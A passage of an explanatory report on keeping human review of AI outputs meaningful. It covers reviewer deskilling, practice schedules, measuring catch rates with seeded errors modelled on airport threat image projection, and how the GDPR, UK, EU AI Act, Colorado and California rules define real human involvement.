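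*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and found that people turned to AI more often when access was cheaper, and that those who had asked it for help did worse once it was gone. The sessions were short, so the results partly reflect whether people kept trying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

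Trainee doctors may even benefit from using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later got better results. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but a plausible reason for the difference from programming is that the AI only marks where to look on the screen, so trainees still do the examination themselves, while trainee programmers who are given finished code have nothing left to work out.

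### Approving code without knowing how it works

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program that an AI agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited the files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that they would be asked questions about their code afterwards.

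The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code much less. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Reviewing the agent's edits did not make up for this. Students who accepted the edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those who let edits through automatically by sending their next request answered 62% correctly. Only seven students reviewed file by file, and they had known more to begin with, so careful review may help less than this gap suggests. A team could approve many sound changes this way and still struggle to say which part of the product a faulty one would break.

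Anthropic (2025) heard something similar when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One recalled that debugging by hand meant reading a lot of code that did not help with the problem, but "you're building a model of how the system works". Staff also took most routine questions to Claude instead of a colleague. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, though they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The senior engineer may also hear less about what people find confusing in the code.

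### What it takes to supervise a coding agent

Some of these engineers worried about losing their coding skills. Anthropic says one reason for concern is a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", something only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Other staff were relaxed, including one who admitted to "atrophying" as a software engineer but expected the skills to come back if they were ever needed.

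The study recorded participants' opinions and did not test their skills. They worked for the company that makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. The study shows that some people close to the technology take the problem seriously, but not how much ability they have lost.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much expertise supervision takes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated the user's expertise at the task from the transcript. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate to expert. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for the rest.

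Expertise here means knowing the subject of the task. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. This suggests that reviewers in a claims office need to know insurance far more than they need to know how the AI system works. It also suggests that bringing every reviewer up to working competence would achieve more than training a few to mastery.

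The figures measure how well people get results from an agent, not how well they catch its mistakes. A session with passing tests can still contain a hidden fault. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because Claude judged users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it. Noticing mistakes like the one the security engineer caught may take much more than intermediate knowledge.

### Skills that can safely lapse

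Nobody can stay in practice at everything, and some skills are not worth keeping. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most stopped when newer languages did it for them. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, faulty or misleading.

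The comparison with programming languages has limits. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules and almost never mistranslates, so few programmers need to check its output. A language model can produce output that looks right but doesn't match the request.

Reviewing is also a separate skill from doing the work. Wu and colleagues argue that people keep this skill only if they do enough real review work and see enough AI failures. Someone who has decided claims by hand for 20 years may never have had to check that a quoted clause exists, and more practice at deciding claims would not teach them to do so.

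An office can decide which skills to maintain by asking whether reviewers would use them to find errors or the office would need them during an outage. Staff can lose practice at laying out letters, but reviewers need to stay able to compare a medical report with the terms of a policy, since they do this in every full check.

### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation has the most developed rules for keeping people in practice at tasks a machine usually does. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research from 2016 as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, after an analysis found more errors in manual flying. US airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, they have had to practise certain situations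 by hand in a simulator, including losing reliable speed readings, as the crew of Air France flight 447 did.

A claims office could, like an airline, require a minimum amount of recent practice, done when work is quiet and recorded for each person. It has even more reason to do this than an airline, because a reviewer needs sound judgement for every draft, while a pilot may never need to take over in an emergency. Reviewers have less need for timed drills, since a letter can wait an hour.

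Feedback is harder to arrange in an office than in a cockpit. A pilot who flies badly sees the aircraft drift off course, but a reviewer who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it. The nearest equivalent to a flight simulator is a set of old files in which an appeal or a later investigation has settled the right answer. Practice also takes more working time in an office, because deciding a claim by hand takes almost twice as long as checking the AI's output, while landing by hand barely changes a flight's arrival time.

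### Practice and its cost in output

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how staff perform with and without it. At the claims office, deciding a claim and writing the letter takes 22 minutes, compared with 12 for a full check. If each of the ten reviewers works without AI for half a day per fortnight, together they will do 150 fewer checks and decide about 82 claims by hand. The office will handle 68 fewer claims out of 3,000, or about 2%. The office can open the AI's drafts afterwards and have a colleague settle any disagreements between the drafts and the reviewers' decisions, which gives reviewers feedback they would otherwise lack.

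Reviewers who record a conclusion before they see the draft already get much of this practice in their normal work. Their office can schedule unaided sessions less often and use them mainly to keep up the skill of writing out full reasons.

In medicine, switching off the AI can harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. If those figures apply, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100. Where AI brings no benefit, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors, unaided practice does not harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues add that the trials may exaggerate the benefit if doctors in the unaided groups had already become used to AI.

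Rotating reviewers between doing and checking can take less time than separate practice sessions. The claims office already has a reason to keep some claims away from the AI, such as those that depend on whether the claimant is believable. Someone has to decide these by hand anyway, so sharing them among all ten reviewers adds only the time lost when people switch tasks or work more slowly than a specialist would. A software team can do the same by having a different engineer each month write a change without an agent in a part of the product they normally only review. This also spreads knowledge of the system beyond one person.

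Training on real AI errors takes even less time. The office can keep the wrong drafts that its reviewers and claimants find, remove personal details and have reviewers spend an hour a month working through them. For ten reviewers, that takes as long as 50 full checks out of 6,000, or less than 1%. The collection should include omissions as well as false statements, and some correct drafts, so that reviewers do not simply learn to reject every draft they see in training. The office also has to update the collection, because a new version of the AI system may make different mistakes.

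Protecting the judgement of junior staff reduces output the most. Wu and colleagues point out that the tasks easiest to hand to an AI are the frequent, well-defined ones on which juniors develop judgement. Suppose a trainee at the claims office takes 44 minutes to decide a claim by hand, so about eight a day, and an experienced reviewer fully checks each one. Together they finish 30 claims that day, the trainee's eight and 22 of the reviewer's own. Two competent reviewers checking AI drafts would finish 60. One training day like this each week would reduce the pair's weekly output by a tenth. This overstates the loss at first, since a new trainee could not properly check 30 drafts a day either.

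On other days, trainees can use the AI in the ways that were associated with better learning in Shen and Tamkin's trial. They might decide a claim before asking the system to explain a clause, or read a finished draft and question it until they can justify each step without help. The experienced reviewer should still be the one who approves the letter.

Trainees' finished work will not show whether they are learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one used AI to practise and the other used it to avoid practice. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests without AI reveal this difference. Every three months, the claims office could give trainees a few settled files to decide without AI, and let them review alone only once they do this well.

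## Test whether reviewers catch errors

Having reviewers decide settled files without AI shows what they can do, but not how many mistakes they catch in a normal day's queue. The override rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose the claims office's reviewers look at all 1,200 drafts, 48 of them wrong, and override 36, or 3%. They could have caught 36 of the 48 errors, or they could have overridden 36 correct drafts and caught no errors at all.

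| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 36 (3%) | 36 (3%) |
| Wrong drafts stopped | 30 | 6 |
| Correct drafts wrongly rejected or changed | 6 | 30 |
| Catch rate | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| False-alarm rate | 6 of 1,152 (0.5%) | 30 of 1,152 (2.6%) |

Team B does more harm than good. If each false alarm turns a correct letter into a wrong one, Team B sends out 72 wrong letters a day, compared with 48 without review. Team A sends out 24.

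The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly reject or change. An office needs it as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that some airport baggage screeners never raised an alarm on ordinary bags, while one did so on 19% of them. Some of those alarms may have been justified, but people clearly differ in how readily they object.

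Signal detection theory separates this readiness from skill. It usually measures skill as d′, which is z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors with 1% false alarms has a d′ of 2.6. One who catches 80% with 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.1, so they are worse at telling right drafts from wrong ones despite catching more errors. Over 1,200 drafts, the second reviewer would stop about 10 more errors and raise about 100 more false alarms. Someone at the office has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra error caught, which is a value judgement, as Scurich (2022) points out in a report on aviation security.

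### Time, edits and confidence

Time per case can show that a reviewer skipped the review, but it can't confirm that a review took place. If opening the file and the medical report takes a minute, a reviewer who approved a draft after 20 seconds did not read them. If the file stayed open for 12 minutes, the reviewer may have been reading carefully or may have been on the phone.

Edit distance, which measures how much of the AI's text a reviewer changed, has a similar weakness. A reviewer can reverse a decision by changing "refuse" to "approve", or rewrite three paragraphs for tone and leave a wrong decision in place. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured the edits that benefits staff made to questions drafted by an AI system. Staff used the draft unchanged 22% of the time and replaced it almost entirely 1% of the time. These figures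 suggest that staff engaged with the drafts, but the researchers needed a panel of experts to learn that the edits had improved the questions.

Reviewers' own confidence is the weakest of these measures. Magesh and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software engineers with AI help wrote code with more security flaws and were more confident that it had none. An office should not use reviewers' own accounts to estimate how many errors they catch, but it should still ask them how the work is going, since they know which screens are confusing and which documents are missing.

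### Fake weapons in airport baggage

A better test is for the office to place errors it already knows about, called seeded errors, in the queue. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands in approval prompts used this method. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 text in which Broadbent described it as a frequent suggestion for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

The most established version of this test is threat image projection (TIP), which airports use. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the system added it. If so, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

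TIP gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also makes threats appear more often, which should help people notice them. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes an experiment with simulated surveillance cameras in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

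The best evidence on how well TIP measures screeners' performance comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones.

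The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is useful for comparing teams or months, but it probably overstates the share of real errors they catch. The study covered one airport and tested whether threat image projection (TIP) measures detection, not whether it improves detection.

TIP for cabin baggage also cannot measure false alarms well, because it adds items to real bags and nobody knows for certain what else is in them. Systems for checked baggage can show complete stored images, including harmless bags. Forensic laboratories run similar tests. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the Houston Forensic Science Center slipped 317 test samples into its normal casework between 2015 and 2018, and 89 of them contained no alcohol.

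### How to seed the claims queue

A claims office can copy this design, using whole files.

1. Collect drafts that the AI system really got wrong, from closed claims where an appeal or investigation has settled the right answer. Include drafts that overlooked a document as well as drafts that misread one.
2. Add an equal number of correct drafts from settled claims, to measure false alarms.
3. Copy the files and change names, dates and claim numbers so that they look current.
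4. Let software choose at random who gets each file and when.
5. Keep the list of seeded files where reviewers cannot see it, and block letters and payments for every file on it.
6. Record the decision, then tell the reviewer that the file was a test and what the right answer was.

The third step takes the most care. Before the Houston laboratory submitted its first test cases, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues studied how each section normally received evidence, so that the tests would look like routine work (*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, 2019).

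Suppose the office adds six wrong and six correct drafts a day to its full checks. Reviewing them takes 144 minutes a day, or 4% of the reviewers' time, and the office will have results for 50 seeded errors after about nine working days.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch 30 of those 50 errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but luck affects any small sample. For *x* errors caught out of *n*, a good approximation to the 95% confidence interval is

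(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96/(*n* + 3.84) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)

Here that gives 59% ± 13 points, or about 46% to 72%. The office can rule out a catch rate of 90%, but cannot tell whether its reviewers miss 30% or 50% of the errors. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones.

Reviewers must be tested on more errors to tell a good team from a poor one when the gap between them is small. The next table gives the number of errors required per team for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same numbers apply when comparing one team before and after a change, such as a lower quota.

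| True catch rates | Seeded errors needed for each | Working days at six a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | about 32 | 6 |
| 80% and 60% | about 82 | 14 |
| 70% and 60% | about 356 | 60 |

Comparing individuals is much harder. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 fictional items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. More items were needed as scores approached 100%, because screeners then differed less.

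If six seeded errors a day are spread across ten claims reviewers, each reviewer sees one about every 1.7 days. Reaching 214 per reviewer would take roughly a year and a half, and by then both the AI system and the reviewer may have changed. The exact number would differ for claims, but a small office should use seeding to judge the review step, not to rank its staff.

The office can also split the results by time of day, queue length and risk tier. Airports also have reason to look at time spent screening. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to find fewer fictional items after ten minutes. EU rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little is known about how performance changes over time.

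Each split leaves fewer errors in each group. If reviewers catch 6 errors out of 10, the confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%, which is almost useless. The office should choose two or three splits in advance, because someone who tries 20 will probably find a "significant" difference by chance. Each split should have only two groups, such as short and long queues, and the office should wait until each group has about 80 errors. Random timing matters because the hardest files might otherwise all arrive in the afternoon.

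An office that sorts work into risk tiers also needs to weight each tier's catch rate by its share of real errors. Suppose the office seeds equal numbers of errors in two tiers, and reviewers catch 80% in the high-risk tier and 40% in the low-risk tier. The simple average is 60%. If three-quarters of the real errors are in the low-risk tier, the weighted rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%, or 50%.

### Objections to seeding

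Reviewers may see seeded errors as a trap, especially if nobody has told them about the practice. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the US body that coordinates forensic standards recommends telling analysts that tests will appear among their cases, but not which ones they are. Airport screeners also know about TIP. Trust also depends on how managers use the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, but a claims office that did the same would mostly be rewarding or penalising luck. Reviewers should also be able to dispute a result, since a "wrong" draft will sometimes be defensible.

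Artificial errors can be too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images to which a system had added a threat item. They judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse or a bomb seemed to pass through a shoe. They judged 65% unrealistic when the item was added to loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% when it was added to a bag.

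People also learn to recognise the tests. In a Dutch police laboratory, firearms examiners spotted 3 of 21 test cases because each contained cartridges from more than one gun, which was rare in real requests. Tests that use real AI mistakes in real files avoid much of this problem, but the office has to keep replacing them. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest items when the average score approaches 90%.

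People may also try harder when they know they are being tested. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* describes a study in which most of the medical laboratories had perfect scores on tests they knew about. When the same laboratories received disguised samples, they scored at least 27 percentage points lower. For the announced tests, some had assigned their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory.

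Staff can also find out about a test that is supposed to be secret. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says that screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran the covert tests than when local staff had run them. Officials suspected that screeners had known about the local tests, and some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

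A claims office can avoid most of this by seeding errors at a low, constant rate all year. Reviewers may still be more alert than they would be otherwise, but that is a benefit as long as the seeding continues. A one-week campaign would measure alertness that disappears when the campaign ends.

The most serious objection is that a seeded error might reach a claimant. Using copies of closed claims removes most of the danger, because no live claim contains the error. The office also needs the block on letters and payments, and each evening someone should compare the number of files inserted with the number withdrawn.

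The testing system can fail unnoticed. GAO found that TIP had been switched off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the agency responsible had no process for checking whether airports were reporting them.

### Blind second review and released errors

Seeding measures how reviewers handle errors the office already knows about. To find other errors, the office can have a second person review a random sample of the same drafts. This review must be blind, as it was when the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced it for firearms evidence and the second analyst did not know what the first had found. At the claims office, the second reviewer should also decide before seeing the AI's draft, because the same persuasive draft could otherwise mislead both people. A third person settles disagreements.

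Suppose second reviewers find 36 wrong drafts over several months, and the first reviewers had stopped 24 of them. The estimated catch rate is 24/36, or 67%. This is probably too high, because wrong drafts that both reviewers miss aren't counted. If there were 12 of these, the true rate would be 24/48, or 50%.

Second review also produces results slowly. Reviewing ten random drafts a day takes two hours, and at a 4% error rate a month's sample of 200 contains only about eight wrong drafts. It is mainly useful for showing what real errors look like, so the office can seed more like them.

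Some errors will come to light only after a letter has gone out. For each one, the office should check the review record to see whether anyone was supposed to read the draft, how long the queue was, which documents the reviewer opened, and whether the reviewer's own conclusion was right before they saw the draft. If the reviewer never opened the file, that suggests a shortage of time, while a close reading suggests a gap in knowledge or a misleading draft. These cases can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because few people appeal and hardly anyone complains about being overpaid.

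### With and without the AI

None of these tests shows whether people would have done better without the AI. To find that out, the office has to randomly assign similar cases to be handled with or without the AI, then compare the results. Suppose reviewers judge 100 settled files, 20 of which the AI got wrong.

| | Right without the draft | Right with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 80 files the AI got right | 70 | 78 |
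| 20 files the AI got wrong | 17 | 12 |
| All 100 files | 87 | 90 |

In this invented result, the AI helps overall, but it also causes reviewers to make five mistakes they would not have made alone. An office that looked only at the total would miss this.

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University ran a trial of this kind with Colorado's labour department, which decides claims for unemployment benefit. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built an AI tool that suggested topics for these questions and drafted them. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 sets of questions. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared sets for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

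All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. It saved four seconds per claim on average, which could easily be due to chance. The tool produced drafts quickly, but on complicated claims the adjudicators spent the time they had gained editing the drafts. The quality reviewers showed no clear preference between questions written with and without the tool.

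If the trial had not included weeks when adjudicators worked without AI, the department could have credited the AI with an improvement that came from better working conditions. Quality reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to those the department had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog to clear. They may also have been more skilled than average, and may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

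The tool may still help some staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the questions those two wrote with it, but two people are too few to base a policy on. The tool ran on a small open model that the department could keep on its own secure system, so a stronger model might do better.

Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias, since adjudicators edited most drafts and improved them. But the trial contained no deliberately planted errors, so it could not measure how many wrong suggestions adjudicators would have caught. It also evaluated the questions but not the decisions that followed from them.

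### What to document

Test results are hard to interpret, or to use later as legal evidence, if nobody has written down what the review was supposed to achieve. The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues includes a template for this. It first covers the task, including its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it, and the rules they work under. It then covers oversight of the task, including its purpose, the tools, the people responsible and their skills and authority, and how problems are reported.

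The template divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. For each layer, the organisation describes how people monitor the work, assess risk, decide and intervene. The claims office might fill in the template like this.

| | Real-time: the reviewer | Systemic: the quality manager | Compliance: the compliance officer |
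|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads the file, then the draft | Follows catch and false-alarm rates each month | Reads test results and complaints each quarter |
| Assess risk | Judges what harm a wrong letter would do | Compares the rates with an agreed minimum | Checks whether errors fall mainly on one group of claimants |
| Decide | Accepts, changes, rejects or refers the draft | Chooses whether to change quotas, tiers or the AI system | Determines whether the office is meeting its duties |
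| Intervene | Corrects the letter or holds similar ones | Stops AI drafting for a type of claim | Requires a correction and checks that it happened |

Filling in the template can expose gaps. When team members applied it to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might have left the work to the other. They also tried it on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These trials show that people can use the template, but nobody measured whether using it led to more errors being caught. The office should therefore put the measured catch rate, with its interval and date, next to each description of what reviewers are supposed to do.

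### Warning signs

The office should agree on the lowest catch rate and highest false-alarm rate it will accept before the first results arrive, while nobody has a reason to defend a bad one. It can then watch for these signs.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve many drafts faster than anyone could open the file | Too little time, or habit | Cut the quota and require a recorded conclusion before the draft appears |
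| Overrides fall while the seeded catch rate also falls | Declining attention, not better AI | Send reviewers fewer and riskier drafts |
| Overrides fall while the seeded catch rate holds steady | Possibly better AI | Confirm with blind second review before reducing checks |
| The seeded catch rate rises above 90% | Seeded errors may be too easy or too familiar | Replace the easiest ones with recent AI mistakes |
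| The catch rate drops when the queue is long | Reviewers skim to keep up | Cap the number of drafts per day and let managers choose what goes unread |
| False alarms rise | Unclear criteria, or fear of missing a test | Discuss wrongly rejected drafts with the team and clarify the rules |
| Claimants report errors of a kind nobody has seeded | The tests no longer match the AI's mistakes | Add those errors to the collection and search released letters for more |
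| The supplier changes the AI model | Old results may no longer apply | Increase blind second review and repeat the seeding test |

If the catch rate for a risk tier stays below the minimum after these changes, the office should stop using AI drafts in that tier until a new test shows that reviewers can catch the errors.

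## What the law accepts as human review

A claimant's lawyer or a regulator is more likely to ask whether a person really took part in a decision than to ask for the office's catch rate, because some rules apply only when no person took part. These rules give companies a reason to add someone who clicks "approve", since that may be enough to exempt the decision. Other laws require a reviewer, which gives companies a reason to appoint the cheapest one who qualifies. Green argues that the requirement can then make a poor system look safe. How well a legal test works therefore depends largely on whether a nominal reviewer can satisfy it.

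### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

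Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, and a company cannot escape it by fabricating human involvement, according to joint guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

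The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualified its staff to judge the cases, and had not heard from the drivers before closing their accounts. The court also ordered Ola to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers.

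The case matters for review steps because Uber had to produce the evidence. Uber could describe a review process, but it lost because it could not show that the people in it had exercised judgement.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, and banks use this score to decide whether to lend. Both companies could say that the bank's staff made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, splitting the work between two companies would have left the applicant without Article 22's protection.

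The court did not say how strong the score's influence has to be, and a high rate of agreement between staff and the score cannot show whether that influence is strong enough.

### The UK's looser rule and its stricter reading

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and its new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When organisations assess whether involvement was meaningful, they have to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can define the term further in regulations.

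Companies may now make most solely automated decisions as long as they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The older restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Companies now have less reason to pretend that someone reviewed a decision, because they can usually admit to full automation and continue. They still have some reason to pretend, because it lets them avoid providing the safeguards.

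The UK regulator, the ICO, has advised that reviewers must actively check a recommendation and be able and willing to go against it. It now also treats a shortlist as fully automated if a recruiter approves it without checking the candidates the AI ranked poorly, according to College Recruiter's *UK regulator calls bullshit on claim by employers that they review applications* (2026), a jobs site's blog post. In the post's example, an AI system picks 50 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only those 50, so software alone has rejected the other 950.

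The rule on automated decisions may not cover simple cut-offs. *Algorithmic Bosses*, a conference presentation on automated management, summarises the ICO's view that applying a yes-or-no eligibility criterion involves no "consideration" and therefore no "decision". On that view, an employer that rejects everyone without a required licence would not need a person to review those rejections, which seems reasonable if the criterion itself is lawful.

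### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act takes the other approach and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

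Under Article 14, developers must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the act names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt a listed system from these rules. But the act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, including those that only prepare material for a person's assessment. A company could therefore be tempted to claim that a system that makes recommendations only prepares material. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which limits how often this will work.

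Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch or the time they get per case. A company could provide a working override button and a training course, and still give reviewers 3 minutes for a check that takes 12. A court could read the duty to provide "support" as covering time, but no court has decided that yet.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing or insurance. Under the definition in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an output has material influence if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

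The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that explain how to apply this. Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). An output is presumed to have influenced the decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about the person, and the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". It is then up to the organisation to prove that the output did not influence the decision.

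To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who decided

- reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to carry out their own review, and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer decided against the AI's output also helps. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who looks only at a ranked list and hires the top name cannot rebut it.

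The department had considered two standards in August. The stricter one would have treated an output as trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The department chose the other, which lets an organisation argue that independent information played a significantly larger part. The August version of that standard did not mention time. Adding time matters because an employer can easily document a reviewer's authority and expertise while setting a quota that leaves too little time to use them.

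If the presumption stands, the organisation must tell the person within 30 days of an adverse decision what part the AI played. The person can then ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The organisation has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft of the rules, also called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision, did not work under the person who had, and was protected from pressure and retaliation.

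The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado cannot enforce it yet. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the earlier law. A court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Staney adds that the adopted rules are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

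### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but treat human involvement differently. They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires the reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside any other information relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently.

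A California employer with such a reviewer is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, including the duties to give advance notice and to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to appoint a reviewer in name only. California relies on the second condition to prevent this, since someone who only glances at the score has not analysed the other information. But California has no presumption like Colorado's, so a regulator may have to check whether a procedure that looks adequate on paper is followed in practice.

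| Rule | Why human involvement matters | What the organisation needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Without it, significant decisions need a contract, a law or explicit consent | Authority, competence, use of all relevant data and real influence |
| UK, 2025 act | Without it, the organisation must provide safeguards, and faces stricter limits on sensitive data | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling |
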